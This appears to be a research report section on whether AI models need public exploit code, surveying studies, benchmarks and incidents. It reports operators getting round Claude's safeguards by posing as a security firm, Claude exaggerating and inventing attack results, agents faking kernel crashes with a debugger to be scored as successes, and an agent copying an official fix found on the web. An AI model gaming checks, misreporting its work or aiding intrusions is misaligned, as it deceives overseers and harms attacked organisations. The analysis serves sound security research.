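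A recent natural experiment gives better evidence of what happens when the supply of exploits suddenly grows. In April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave a group of large American firms early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is good at finding software flaws. In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, Mosk (2026) compared these firms with 26 large firms outside China that did not yet have access. The number of vulnerabilities the Glasswing firms disclosed rose by at least two-thirds, as did the number with public exploit code. But both before and after the launch, attackers exploited about 6.5 of the vulnerabilities these firms disclosed each month within three months.

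EPSS gave the new flaws about the same chance of exploitation as earlier ones. Mosk suggests that attackers have limited capacity and choose the flaws with the best expected return. The counts are small, so they rule out a doubling of attacks but not a moderate change, and the study followed each vulnerability for only a few months. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) shows a similar trend over a longer period. The ratio of newly exploited to published vulnerabilities fell from 2.7% in the second half of 2023 to 1.4% in the first half of 2026. The number exploited still grew, but more slowly than the number published.

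If attackers lack time and skill more than they lack exploits, one more public exploit adds little to the danger, and anything that reduces the time or skill they need adds more. An AI model might do that. Whether filtering out exploit code would remove this help depends on how much of it comes from exploits in the model's training data.

### The dispute over releasing offensive tools

Security professionals argued about public attack tools long before language models could be trained on them. In IBM's *When offensive security knowledge becomes AI training data*, Patrick Fussell, who runs the company's attacker-simulation team, describes both sides. Critics say that publishing such tools makes attacks easier and speeds up harm. Supporters answer that defenders need the same tools, that secrecy is weak protection, and that capable attackers will work out the techniques anyway. Fussell thinks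 sharing among professionals usually does more good than harm, provided they consider their audience.

The critics can show that attackers use the tools. At the Virus Bulletin conference in 2020, Paul Litvak of the security company Intezer presented a map linking open-source offensive tools to the groups using them. Litvak had collected 129 such tools and searched malware samples and published threat reports for signs of them. The users ranged from ordinary criminals to state-backed groups. The most popular tools were libraries for hiding code in the memory of other programs and tools for controlling computers remotely. Commercial products also leak to attackers. Recorded Future (2026) lists Cobalt Strike, which its makers sell for authorised tests, among the programs most often associated with attackers' activity after exploiting a vulnerability in the first half of 2026.

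A map of users doesn't show what those groups would have done without the tools. A state-backed group that borrows a free library may only be saving its programmers a few weeks, or making its work harder to trace. Litvak's data do contain a clue about less skilled groups, because attackers rarely adopted tools that took real understanding to use. Litvak suggested that developers could discourage misuse by making their tools more complicated.

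Supporters have evidence that defenders use public code too. *Set an Exploit to Catch an Exploit* (2026) presents a system that turns PoCs into rules for finding attacks in computer logs. Its evaluation covered 45 vulnerabilities, 37 of which had a published detection rule. For 33 of those 37, a PoC had been public for a median of 22 days before the first rule appeared. Defenders who could work directly from the PoC would therefore gain about three weeks, during which attackers already have the code.

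*Adaptive Exploit Generation against Security Devices and Security APIs* (2024) points out that a PoC can also convince a system's operators that they are affected, without anyone else having to access the system, and can help them convince their managers that the matter is urgent. But the slower repairs in Kenna's data count against the idea that releasing code before a patch speeds up defence in general.

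Some evidence also backs the supporters' claim about capable attackers. VulnCheck found that more than half of the 2025 vulnerabilities used in ransomware attacks were first identified because attackers were already exploiting them as zero-days. About a third still had no public or commercial exploit in January 2026. The gangs behind these attacks, or their suppliers, did not need a published exploit.

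The evidence suggests that skilled groups use public tools for convenience and would lose some time without them. Groups with little skill depend on public tools much more, but only on the ones that are easy to use. The case for delaying publication until people have had time to install a patch is stronger than the case for never publishing.

### Between the download and the break-in

Many exploits don't work as published. In *Real-World Usability of Vulnerability Proof-of-Concepts*, Dang, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 470,921 PoC reports from 13 websites. They then picked 150 vulnerabilities at random and asked security researchers, each with more than three years of experience, to reproduce them by hand. Two groups tested all 150 separately and compared results.

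The researchers first used only the information in the reports and reproduced 42 of the 150 vulnerabilities, or 28%. They then drew on their own knowledge, other sources and language models to reproduce another 76, for a total of 118, or 78.7%. They could not reproduce the remaining 32. Excluding the time spent setting up the vulnerable software, PoCs that ran as code took about three hours each on average, and those that required a person to carry out a series of actions took about five and a half.

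Only 58% of all reports in the collection included the steps needed to trigger the flaw, and fewer than 1% described how to tell that the attempt had worked. People who write PoCs often assume that readers know the affected product well. A reader who doesn't has to guess what was left out and, if the attempt fails, work out whether the cause is the guess, the code or the target.

An exploit may depend on exactly how one release of a program arranges its memory, and on a different release it may crash the program without giving the attacker control. An old exploit can also stop working because it needs programming tools or libraries that no longer run on a modern computer. Dang and colleagues found that one old Metasploit module failed for this reason, although the vulnerability was still there.

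The test overstates some of the difficulties attackers face. Of the 32 failures, 22 happened because the researchers couldn't set up the vulnerable software, often because the old version was no longer available. An attacker doesn't need to install the old version, since the victim is already running it. The sample also went back to 2003, and attackers are more interested in recent flaws.

In other ways, the test was easier than a real attack. The researchers knew which software they were testing and could see its error messages, and nobody was trying to stop them. An attacker often has to guess the version and settings of a remote machine, behind security products that may recognise a well-known exploit. If the public code is only a proof of concept, the attacker may also have to build a working exploit from it.

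Even a working exploit usually accomplishes only part of an attack. A ransomware gang that has broken into one server still has to gain wider permissions, spread to other machines and find the data and backups that matter, all without being noticed. A criminal who only wants to mine cryptocurrency on the server can skip most of these steps, which may be one reason mining software appeared so soon on the Japanese server hit through React2Shell.

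The obstacles were much smaller with React2Shell, which had a working PoC and a module within two days. When a flaw is in popular software and the exploit code is reliable, as in this case, public code is close to being available in practice, but most public exploits are less convenient to use.

### People with and without a model

Language models helped with 49 of the 76 vulnerabilities that Dang and colleagues reproduced at the second attempt. For 37, a model filled in missing details, such as a suitable operating system. For nine, it identified the cause of an error, and for three it rewrote an exploit that no longer ran, including the old Metasploit module. The remaining 27 needed only information from other public reports about the same flaw. The models were versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which are far weaker than those available now.

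Models had a part in 49 of the 76 repairs, but this is not strong evidence of uplift because the experiment had no comparison group with the same extra time and web access but no model. Experienced researchers might have solved many of the 49 problems with a search engine and more patience. The experiment also included no novices, who might gain more from a model because they know less, or gain less because they can't tell when it is wrong.

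Meta ran a trial with a clearer comparison in 2024. In *CyberSecEval 3*, Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues asked 62 Meta employees, about half of them experts in attacking systems, to break into practice machines. Each person spent an hour attacking one machine with web access alone, then an hour attacking another with both the web and Meta's Llama 3 405B model. Novices completed 22% more stages of the attack with the model, but results varied so much from person to person that the difference was not statistically significant. Everyone also used the model in the second hour, so some of the improvement may have come from practice.

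That trial's finding of no significant uplift is weak evidence about the models of 2024 and almost no evidence about those of 2026. Its sample of 62 people was far too small to detect the modest differences that matter for a filter. It also tested Llama 3, which mostly answered questions, while current models can run tools, read the results and try again by themselves.

Fussell believes the gap has already narrowed a lot. Fussell says that six years ago, a less experienced attacker who read about a new technique still had to build a test system, fix whatever went wrong and practise, which gave defenders time. Now someone with a reasonably good model and some patience can build attacks that used to require years of experience. This is a practitioner's judgement, not backed by measurements, but it fits the kinds of help that models gave in the experiment by Dang and colleagues.

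Much of that help was ordinary technical work, such as choosing an operating system, explaining a compiler error or replacing an outdated library. A model could learn to do these things from harmless documents, so filtering out exploits would leave most of this knowledge in place. Filtering could still make a model less able to fill a gap in one exploit by drawing on many similar ones in its training data.

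### Two attacks that combined models with public tools

In November 2025, Anthropic published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, a report on an operation it had detected in mid-September and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group had built a system around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and used it to target roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group broke into a small number of them. The operators got round the model's safeguards by pretending to work for a security company carrying out legitimate tests.

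The tools were mostly ordinary open-source programs for scanning networks, cracking passwords and exploiting known kinds of flaw. The group built the software that connected these tools to the model and kept the work going. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the hands-on work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each attack. Claude looked for weaknesses, wrote and tested exploit code, tried stolen passwords on other systems and sorted the data it found by value.

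Claude's main weakness was that it often exaggerated its results and sometimes made them up. It reported login details that did not work and presented public information as an important discovery. The operators had to check its claims, which slowed them down. Since this was a state-sponsored group, it could presumably have used the same public tools without a model. Claude seems to have added speed and the ability to work on many targets at once, which would ease the shortage of capacity that Mosk suspects.

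The attacker that Amazon described in February 2026 was much less skilled. In *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale*, CJ Moses, the company's head of security, reported that a Russian-speaking attacker who was after money had used several commercial AI services to get into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries. Firewalls control the traffic into and out of a network. The attacks ran from 11 January to 18 February.

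The attacker did not exploit any vulnerability in the firewalls. The owners had left the login pages open to the internet, with weak passwords and no two-factor authentication. AI helped the attacker plan the operation and write scripts that tried passwords and processed the stolen settings on a large scale. Once inside a network, the attacker used well-known public tools, including Metasploit's remote-control program and Mimikatz, which extracts passwords from Windows computers.

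This attacker did worst with public exploits, despite having free access to them and to capable models. The attacker's notes listed several known vulnerabilities and recorded repeated failures to exploit them, because targets had installed the patch, had closed the relevant connection or had never had the flaw. According to Amazon, the attacker struggled to compile exploits and to solve problems that the standard plan did not cover, and moved on to easier victims when a network was well defended.

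Filtering exploit code from the training data would not have kept this attacker out, because they got in through weak passwords. It might have hindered the espionage group, whose model wrote exploit code, but a group that could build its own system for directing the model could also have supplied the missing material. Both attackers benefited mostly from general programming and from running familiar tools faster and on more targets.

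Later models may not fail at the same points. Mosk cites a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which Claude Mythos Preview attempted a simulated attack on a company network, from the first survey of the network to full control. It completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. No one was defending the simulated network, so the result doesn't show how often the model would succeed against real companies. But it means that the trouble Amazon's attacker had after the first login is a poor guide to what a similar attacker could do with a stronger model.

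## Must a model have seen an exploit in training to reproduce it?

A model can write an exploit it has never seen. In a project with Anthropic, Xiao, Killian and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5 against 2,849 smart contracts (programs that hold and move cryptocurrency) with no known vulnerabilities. Each model found two new flaws and exploited them in a simulation. Nobody had published an exploit for either flaw, so the models could not have memorized one in training.

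Researchers can use knowledge cutoffs to estimate how much having seen a particular exploit helps a model. If a vulnerability became public after the model's cutoff, its exploit was missing from the training data, much as if a perfect filter had removed it. Researchers can compare how well the model exploits those vulnerabilities and older ones. If it does much better on the older ones, it was probably relying on what it had read about them. If it does about equally well on both, removing individual exploits from its training data would probably achieve little.

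Comparing how well a model exploits vulnerabilities disclosed before and after its training cutoff is a natural experiment, because the disclosure dates determine the groups and no one has to train a second model. The cutoff removes more than an exploit filter would, since it also excludes the patch, the CVE record and the news coverage of any flaw disclosed later.

### From a patch to a proof of concept

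*Patch-to-PoC* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of this kind. It gave AI agents 100 patches for the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs most servers and Android phones, and asked them for a PoC for the flaw each one fixed. All 100 flaws came from KernelCTF, a Google program that pays researchers for working kernel exploits, so people had already shown that each flaw was exploitable. The exploit code and a technical explanation are now public for many of them.

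An agent received only the patch. An automatic process built the kernel as it was just before the patch and ran it in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that can crash safely. The agent could read the kernel's source code, write and run test programs, and inspect the kernel's memory with a debugger, but it had no internet access. It typically worked out from the patch what the old code had failed to handle, wrote a program to trigger the failure, and revised the program based on the result. Successful runs in the stronger setting took about five attempts on average.

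The stronger setting, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex Max at its highest level of reasoning, reproduced 56 of the 100 flaws. The weaker one, GPT-5.1 Codex at a medium level, reproduced 47. Including failures, the stronger setting took 19 minutes and cost $4 per flaw on average. On a different set of kernel flaws, a leading fuzzing tool without a language model needed nearly 12 hours for each success, while the stronger setting needed 17 minutes on most of that set.

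Any kernel crash counted as a success. Pu and colleagues checked the successes in the stronger setting by hand to confirm that the right flaw had caused the crash. They found four cases in which an agent had used the debugger to fake a crash, and counted these as failures.

Both models had a stated knowledge cutoff of 30 September 2024. The stronger setting succeeded on 34 of the 58 flaws patched by then (58.6%) and 22 of the 42 patched later (52.4%). The weaker setting succeeded on 28 of 58 (48.3%) and 19 of 42 (45.2%). If the cutoff made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large 55% of the time for the stronger setting (p = 0.55) and 84% of the time for the weaker one (p = 0.84).

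Pu and colleagues also checked whether one group was harder than the other. Race conditions, flaws that appear only when two operations happen with particular timing, were much harder for the agents to reproduce, and they made up 24% of each group. The main types of memory error were also distributed similarly across the two groups.

These results mean a model can often rebuild a PoC from the patch alone, for a few dollars, even when the flaw is newer than its training data. Maintainers have to release patches, so filtering out published PoCs can't stop an attacker with a capable model from using this method.

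### How large an effect could the kernel test have missed?

Pu and colleagues conclude that success "is not sensitive to" the knowledge cutoff. That is stronger than their data allow, because the groups are small. For the stronger setting, the gap between 58.6% and 52.4% is 6.2 percentage points. Its standard error, a measure of how much the gap would vary by chance from one sample of flaws to another, is:

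√(0.586 × 0.414 / 58 + 0.524 × 0.476 / 42) ≈ 0.101, or 10.1 percentage points

A rough 95% interval, 1.96 standard errors on each side of the observed gap, is 6.2 ± 19.7 points, or about −14 to +26.

At the upper end of the interval, the success rate would fall from about 59% to 33% if a model had never seen anything about a flaw, and a filter with the same effect would prevent more than two-fifths of the successes. If the effect were zero, the filter would prevent none. Negative values would mean that models do better on flaws they have never read about, which probably reflects chance or easier cases more than any benefit from ignorance.

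A study of this size would usually detect a gap only if it were about 28 points or more. A filter that prevented one-twelfth of successes, as in the earlier hypothetical example, would lower the 58.6% success rate by about five points. Detecting that reliably would take around 1,600 flaws in each group, and KernelCTF had only 116 cases when the study began.

Another experiment in *Patch-to-PoC* produced a clearer result from the same 100 flaws. Developers attach a message to each patch explaining the change. When Pu and colleagues hid these messages, the stronger setting's success rate fell from 56% to 39%. It reproduced 23 flaws only with the message and 6 only without it. By contrast, when they repeated the original test unchanged, 11 flaws succeeded only in the first run and 7 only in the second. Testing the same flaws with and without the message makes the comparison more sensitive, because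 differences in difficulty between flaws cancel out.

Only 8 of the 100 messages gave steps for triggering the flaw. Most just acknowledged a problem and gave some context, but that still helped. Information available to an agent during the task therefore had a measurable effect, while the effect of what its model might have read in training was too small to distinguish from chance.

### A larger benchmark with weaker models

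*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) assembled 1,507 vulnerabilities from 188 open-source projects. An agent received a short description of a vulnerability and the source code from before the fix. To succeed, it had to produce an input that crashed the old version but not the patched one. For each of four models, more than 50 of the vulnerabilities were dated after the model's cutoff. The table shows their results alongside those from the kernel study.

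| Study and model | Success before cutoff | Success after cutoff | Fall, in percentage points | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pu and colleagues, stronger setting | 34 of 58 (58.6%) | 22 of 42 (52.4%) | 6.2 | 0.55 |
| Pu and colleagues, weaker setting | 28 of 58 (48.3%) | 19 of 42 (45.2%) | 3.0 | 0.84 |
| Wang and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 169 of 1,419 (11.9%) | 11 of 88 (12.5%) | −0.6 | 0.87 |
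| Wang and colleagues, GPT-4.1 | 133 of 1,365 (9.7%) | 8 of 142 (5.6%) | 4.1 | 0.13 |
| Wang and colleagues, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning | 108 of 1,394 (7.7%) | 9 of 113 (8.0%) | −0.2 | 0.86 |
| Wang and colleagues, o4-mini | 33 of 1,365 (2.4%) | 4 of 142 (2.8%) | −0.4 | 0.77 |

Three of the four CyberGym models did slightly better on flaws from after the cutoff. GPT-4.1 solved 8 of the 142 later flaws, fewer than the roughly 14 it would have solved at its earlier rate. Wang and colleagues found no significant difference for any model, with all p-values above 0.1 in both statistical tests.

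CyberGym is large, but it doesn't settle the question much better than the kernel study. The groups after the cutoff are still small, and success rates are so low that a fall of a few percentage points would eliminate a large share of the successes. For GPT-5, the rough 95% interval is consistent with a fall of up to five points, or about two-thirds of its successes.

In a harder version of the task, GPT-4.1 had to find and trigger the target flaw without any description, which is where memory ought to help most. It succeeded on 3.5% of flaws overall and on 5 of the 142 (3.5%) disclosed after its cutoff. Five successes are too few for a firm conclusion, but the matching rates are what one would expect if the model was analysing the code rather than recalling the flaw.

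These models are all old. *SoK* (2026), a survey of AI in vulnerability research, reports that by November 2026 agents had found and confirmed flaws in real software at an expert level without human help. Better reasoning should make a model rely less on remembered exploits, although a larger model may also remember more of them.

### Signs that memory does help

*PentestEval* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) splits penetration testing into stages and tests nine models on 12 simulated targets. An appendix compares tasks involving flaws disclosed before each model's cutoff with all other tasks. All nine models were better at listing a target's possible weaknesses on the pre-cutoff tasks, but better at writing working exploits on the others. GPT-4o's exploit-writing score was 0.06 on the pre-cutoff tasks and 0.55 on the others.

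The second group mixes newly disclosed flaws with 83 that were undisclosed or had no CVE number, and some of these, such as weak passwords, can be very easy to exploit. This result therefore doesn't show that reading about a flaw makes a model worse at exploiting it. The first result also has an explanation other than training data. To list weaknesses, the models proposed searches of sites such as Exploit-DB, and a flaw with a public record is easier to find that way whether or not the model remembers it. Yang and colleagues also supplied details of each flaw when they asked for an exploit, so the models had less need to remember them. Their appendix therefore provides little evidence about what a filter would do.

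Disguising a known flaw can test whether a model relies on memory without comparing old cases with new ones. *CheckerBench* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to write checkers, rules that let an analysis tool find a type of bug in source code. It ran 100 of these tasks in two reworded versions, one that kept the names in the original code and one that replaced them. Replacing the names reduced how often Claude Opus 4.8 could identify the exact CVE from 10% to 1%, but its success rate on the tasks fell by only 3 percentage points. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, identification fell from 8% to 1% and success fell by 2 percentage points.

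A drop of two or three tasks out of 100 could easily be chance. But the models identified only 7 to 9 fewer CVEs, so even if recognition had decided the outcome in a third of those cases, overall success would have fallen by only about two or three tasks. Memory could therefore matter a lot for the few flaws a model recognises and still have little effect on its average success rate.

CheckerBench is also an imperfect stand-in for filtering. Its tasks are defensive, and the agents were given the patch. New names may stop a model from recognising a flaw, but unlike a filter, they don't remove anything it learned from the exploit.

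Stronger evidence for memory comes from software repair. Huang, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Outrunning LLM Cutoffs*, asked agents to fix 534 Linux kernel bugs. The agents produced a patch equivalent to the developer's up to 25% more often for bugs fixed before the model's training cutoff than for bugs fixed later. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of AI-written code, cites a similar result from SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of programming problems. Given only a problem's description, models named the faulty file up to 76% of the time, compared with up to 53% for projects outside the benchmark.

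In these repair tests, a model scores well by giving the same answer people gave before. To count as equivalent, a kernel patch had to match the developer's fix in structure and logic, which is much easier for a model that has seen the fix. A PoC only has to trigger the flaw, and there may be many ways to do that. The kernel also changes over time, so newer bugs may be harder for reasons unrelated to memorization. Even so, the repair results are a good reason not to conclude that there is no effect just because the exploit studies didn't find one.

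### Cutoff dates and what a model has read

The cutoff comparison works only if the dates show which exploits were in the training data, which they do only roughly. Pu and colleagues sorted flaws by patch date, but exploits often appear later. KernelCTF releases exploit code only after a period for repairs, so a flaw patched in August 2024 could be in the "before" group even though its exploit came out after the cutoff. *PoCEvolve* (2026), another project that generates PoCs from patches, found that developers had patched 97.1% of the flaws in its dataset before public disclosure. The median delay was 18 days and the average was 147.

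Comparing dates can also wrongly suggest that a model did not see a flaw in training. *MobileCybench* (2026) points out that a software maker's own advisory can reveal a flaw before its CVE record appears, and that a company can change the model behind an unchanged product name. Developers may also add newer material late in training. According to *Beyond Passing Tests*, the first phase of training for Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra used data up to September 2025, but later phases used data up to May 2026. Several leading Chinese developers do not state a cutoff.

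Both kinds of error make the groups more alike, so the gap between them understates any real effect. Suppose that having seen an exploit raises a model's success rate by 10 percentage points, but that the training data included exploits for only half the flaws in the "before" group. The expected gap would be 5 points if the data included no exploits for the "after" group, and 4 points if it included exploits for a tenth of that group.

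Differences in difficulty between older and newer flaws can distort the comparison in either direction. *JavaVulBench* (2026), which tests whether models can detect flaws in Java code, found that the four strongest commercial models did better on flaws from after their training cutoffs, and suggests that the older cases were harder. If the older cases in the exploit studies were also harder, that could have hidden a benefit from memory.

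The test is harder to run on newer models. Many now have training cutoffs in mid-2026, which leaves only a few months of new flaws to test them on. *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (2026), for instance, includes only three CVEs from after the cutoff.

### From a crash to a working exploit

The kernel and CyberGym tests stop at a crash, but most attackers want control of the machine, which is much harder to achieve. *ExploitBench* (2026) divides the work into 16 stages, from reaching the faulty code to running the attacker's own code, and applies them to 41 flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, report that every model tested could reach or trigger the flaws. In the benchmark's standard set-up, only Claude Mythos Preview managed to run its own code, which it did on 21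 of the flaws over two versions of the test.

*ExploitGym* (2026) gives the model an input that already triggers the flaw, which is where CyberGym ends, and requires it to produce a working exploit. Within two hours, Mythos Preview exploited the intended flaw in 157 of 898 tasks, and the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 15.

Published exploits might matter more at these later stages, because the methods for getting past a system's defences are more specialised than those for causing a crash. A cutoff comparison that ended with a crash would miss any such effect. In at least one case, however, a model went beyond the published work. For one V8 flaw, Mythos Preview built an exploit that worked almost every time, while the known public ones depended on luck. One of the benchmark's creators had privately discussed the same approach with the developer of an earlier exploit, and they had dismissed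 it as too complex.

Smart contracts allow a comparison using complete exploits, because a model succeeds by taking money in a simulation. Xiao and colleagues collected 405 contracts that attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025. Ten models together exploited 207 of them (51%). Of the 34 contracts attacked after the models' training cutoffs, three of the models together exploited 19 (56%). The two rates combine different numbers of models, so they can't measure the effect of a cutoff precisely, but they show no sign that success collapses when the published exploit is missing from the training data.

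A later test puts a tighter limit on how much having seen an exploit could help. Cheng and colleagues ran Mythos Preview on 12 contracts whose exploits were reported after the training cutoffs of all the models tested. Given eight attempts at each, it exploited all 12. With so few cases, its true success rate could be as low as about 74%, so having seen the exploits could add at most about 26 percentage points on tasks like these. The result may not apply to browsers or operating systems, because smart contracts are unusually favourable targets. Their code is public, and the model could test each attack on an exact copy.

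### Older exploits of the same kind

None of these comparisons removes the thousands of older exploits that a model may have read. A kernel flaw disclosed in 2025 often resembles earlier flaws, so a model can apply the same technique to it without having seen the new exploit. A filter would remove the older examples too, so it could reduce models' success by more than the cutoff studies suggest, especially at writing complete exploits.

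*EvoPoC* (2026) offers weak evidence that older knowledge matters. It describes a system that gives GPT-5 general lessons drawn from past attacks on smart contracts. GPT-5 produced valid PoCs for all four test flaws disclosed after its training cutoff when it had these lessons, and for none of them when it didn't. But GPT-5 also failed on all 88 cases in the main test when it worked from the contract code without the lessons, so its difficulty was not specific to new flaws. The system also supplied the lessons through retrieval, so the result can't show whether GPT-5 would have needed them in its training data.

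## How much does a public exploit add when a model is handed it?

A public exploit can help a model a great deal if the model is good enough to use the code and the task is hard enough to need it. In the main controlled test, one strong model succeeded on 15 of 45 tasks without a PoC and 31 with one, while a weaker model running in the same software failed every task either way. For many flaws in open-source programs, a patch or even a short description already gives a model enough information.

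The models in these experiments were all trained on ordinary, unfiltered data. The results therefore show how much retrieval adds to what a model already knows, which is what an attacker gains by pasting in an exploit.

### The same tasks with and without a PoC

*Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* introduces KEX-bench, a benchmark of 45 tasks based on 40 CVEs, half of them in the Linux kernel and half in the Windows kernel. In each task, the model must produce one building block of an attack, such as finding where the kernel sits in memory, redirecting the processor to a chosen address, or writing a chosen value to a chosen place. An attacker would need further steps to take over a machine.

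Every agent attempted each task both with and without a PoC, and always received a description of the vulnerability and the patch. An agent without the PoC is roughly in the position of an attacker on the day a patch comes out, while an agent with it is in the position of an attacker after someone has published code. The researchers turned off web search so that no agent could fetch the PoC. The agents could build and run programs on a virtual machine with the vulnerable kernel, examine its memory with a debugger and try again, up to a limit of 200 tool calls on Linux and 300 on Windows.

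For each run, a checking program outside the agent's reach picked a fresh random target, such as a value and the address to write it to, then inspected the kernel to see whether the agent had hit it. A crash or the agent's own report of success did not count. Replaying an old exploit unchanged would fail because its code was written for a different target. The researchers tested the Linux checker three times each on 4 exploits that should pass and 104 cases that should fail, and it classified all of them correctly.

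The table shows results for most of the eleven combinations of model and agent software. Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode are agent programs, which let a model use tools and feed the tools' output back to it.

| Model and agent software | Linux without PoC (of 25) | Linux with PoC (of 25) | Windows without PoC (of 20) | Windows with PoC (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Code | 14 | 23 | 1 | 8 |
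| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Code | 7 | 19 | 0 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, OpenCode | 4 | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| GPT-5.4, Codex | 5 | 12 | 1 | 7 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, Codex | 3 | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenCode | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Code | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.5, OpenCode | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma 4 31B, OpenCode | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Across all eleven combinations, the PoC roughly tripled the number of successes, from 37 to 113 out of 495 attempts. More than three-quarters of the attempts with a PoC still failed.

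On Linux, the PoC seems to have helped Opus 4.6 mostly with getting from a crash to control. Without it, Opus triggered a kernel fault in 21 of the 25 tasks but achieved the required result in only 14. Pu and colleagues also found that agents can often get from a Linux patch to a crash on their own. A PoC can show which object in memory to corrupt and what order to do the steps in, both of which are hard for an agent to guess from the patch.

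Without a PoC, Opus caused a crash in only 5 of the 20 Windows tasks, so it often failed to reach the flaw. Microsoft does not publish the kernel's source code, so the agents had to work out what changed by taking apart the compiled drivers. This probably explains much of the difference, but the Windows tasks also had a different goal, different tools and a different call limit, so the benchmark can't isolate the effect of closed source.

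### Which models can use the code

Haiku 4.5, a smaller, cheaper model, gained little from a PoC. In Claude Code, it caused 3 kernel faults on Linux without a PoC but solved nothing with or without one. In OpenCode, the PoC added only 2 successes. The two open-weight models, Kimi K2.5 and Gemma 4 31B, gained about as little. A PoC is written for one purpose, and weak models mostly could not understand it well enough to redirect it towards a different target.

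The strongest model did not gain the most, either. On Linux, Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code gained 12 tasks and Opus 4.6 gained 9, partly because Opus had already solved 14 without a PoC. The value of a PoC may therefore rise as models become able to use it, then fall once they can solve the tasks without it. Opus may have been past that peak on Linux in this benchmark. No model was close to it on Windows, where each solved at most one task without a PoC.

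Opus 4.6 is no longer among the best models, and Claude Mythos Preview did far better than it on ExploitGym. KEX-bench has no results for models of that strength, but they would probably solve more of the Linux tasks without a PoC, so a PoC would help them less.

The software that runs the model also matters, and an attacker with the right exploit and a capable model can still fail because of it. Given the same PoCs, Sonnet 4.6 solved 19 Linux tasks in Claude Code and 10 in OpenCode. That difference of 9 tasks is as large as the one the PoC made for Opus. OpenCode made more attempts on the tasks that only Claude Code solved, but it often ran out of tool calls or never submitted its work to the checker.

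### What one run per task can show

Each number in the table comes from one run per task, and a model that solves a task once may fail the next time. To see how much the results vary, the researchers ran GPT-5.4 with the PoC five more times on all 25 Linux tasks. It solved 10, 10, 8, 10 and 13 of them. Each time, it solved more than the 5 it had solved without a PoC, but the researchers ran that test only once.

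Opus's gains are unlikely to be due to chance. The published totals don't show which tasks it solved in both settings. But even on the least favourable assumption about which tasks changed, if the PoC made no difference, a gap as large as the one on Linux would arise at most about 2% of the time, and one as large as the gap on Windows at most about 4%. Small differences further down the table, such as a rise from 0 to 1 or 2, could easily be luck.

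Single runs also understate what a patient attacker can do. GPT-5.4 solved about 10 of the 25 Linux tasks in a typical run, but solved 21 at least once across five runs. An attacker with a private copy of the target can keep trying until an attempt works. Retrying would presumably raise success without a PoC too, so the gap might shrink or grow. Measuring that change would require repeated runs both with and without a PoC.

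Models tested without a PoC may still have memorized some of the exploits in training, since only one of the 40 CVEs appeared after Opus 4.6's knowledge cutoff and public exploits existed for many of the others. Even so, Opus did much better when given the exploit code. For these flaws, filtering the training data would remove the model's unreliable recall of the exploit, but an attacker could still supply the code.

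### GPT-4 and fifteen one-day vulnerabilities

A well-known 2024 experiment found a much larger gap, but it tested the effect of giving a model the CVE description, not a public exploit. *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024) tested ten models on 15 flaws in open-source software, mostly web applications. With the description, GPT-4 exploited 13 of the 15 (87%) in at least one of five attempts. Without it, GPT-4 exploited one (7%). The other nine models exploited none. At GPT-4's 40% success rate per attempt, an exploit cost about $8.80.

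The agent was simple, with just 91 lines of code connecting GPT-4 to a web browser, a terminal, a code interpreter and web search results. *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Rohlf, 2024) argues that GPT-4 was probably using the search results to find and run other people's exploits rather than writing its own. Rohlf found public exploits for 11 of the flaws, most of them only a few lines long and all linked from the flaws' entries in the US government's vulnerability database.

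The paper supports the central part of the criticism. It lists web search among the agent's tools and reports no run without it. It also contains no record of what the agent read, so readers can't check whether GPT-4 copied an exploit in any particular case. Rohlf suggested supplying the description with search turned off, and tried this by hand on one flaw. GPT-4 failed because the description left out a detail that the public PoCs included.

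Later evidence makes copying more plausible. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) describes a software repair test in which a coding agent kept its default web access. The agent's first four actions after reading the bug report were web requests, and the fourth fetched the official fix. The agent then submitted a repair and cited the page it had copied from. It was newer than GPT-4 and had a defensive task, but an agent with an offensive task would probably also copy an answer it could look up.

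But copying can't easily explain every success. GPT-4 exploited 13 flaws and Rohlf found exploits for 11, so GPT-4 exploited at least two flaws for which Rohlf had found none. The agent might have found exploits that Rohlf missed, or used other published material. One of the 15 attacks came from an academic paper that explained the technique. Testing one flaw by hand, without the agent's tools and repeated attempts, also doesn't show that GPT-4 always needed an exploit.

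The description told the agent which flaw to attack and therefore what to search for, so the gap between 87% and 7% doesn't measure the value of the description alone. Without the description, the agent had to find the flaw first. It identified the right one in five cases, a third of the total, but exploited only one of those. Fang and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 was much better at exploiting flaws than at finding them, which is reasonable if "exploiting" includes looking up how to do it.

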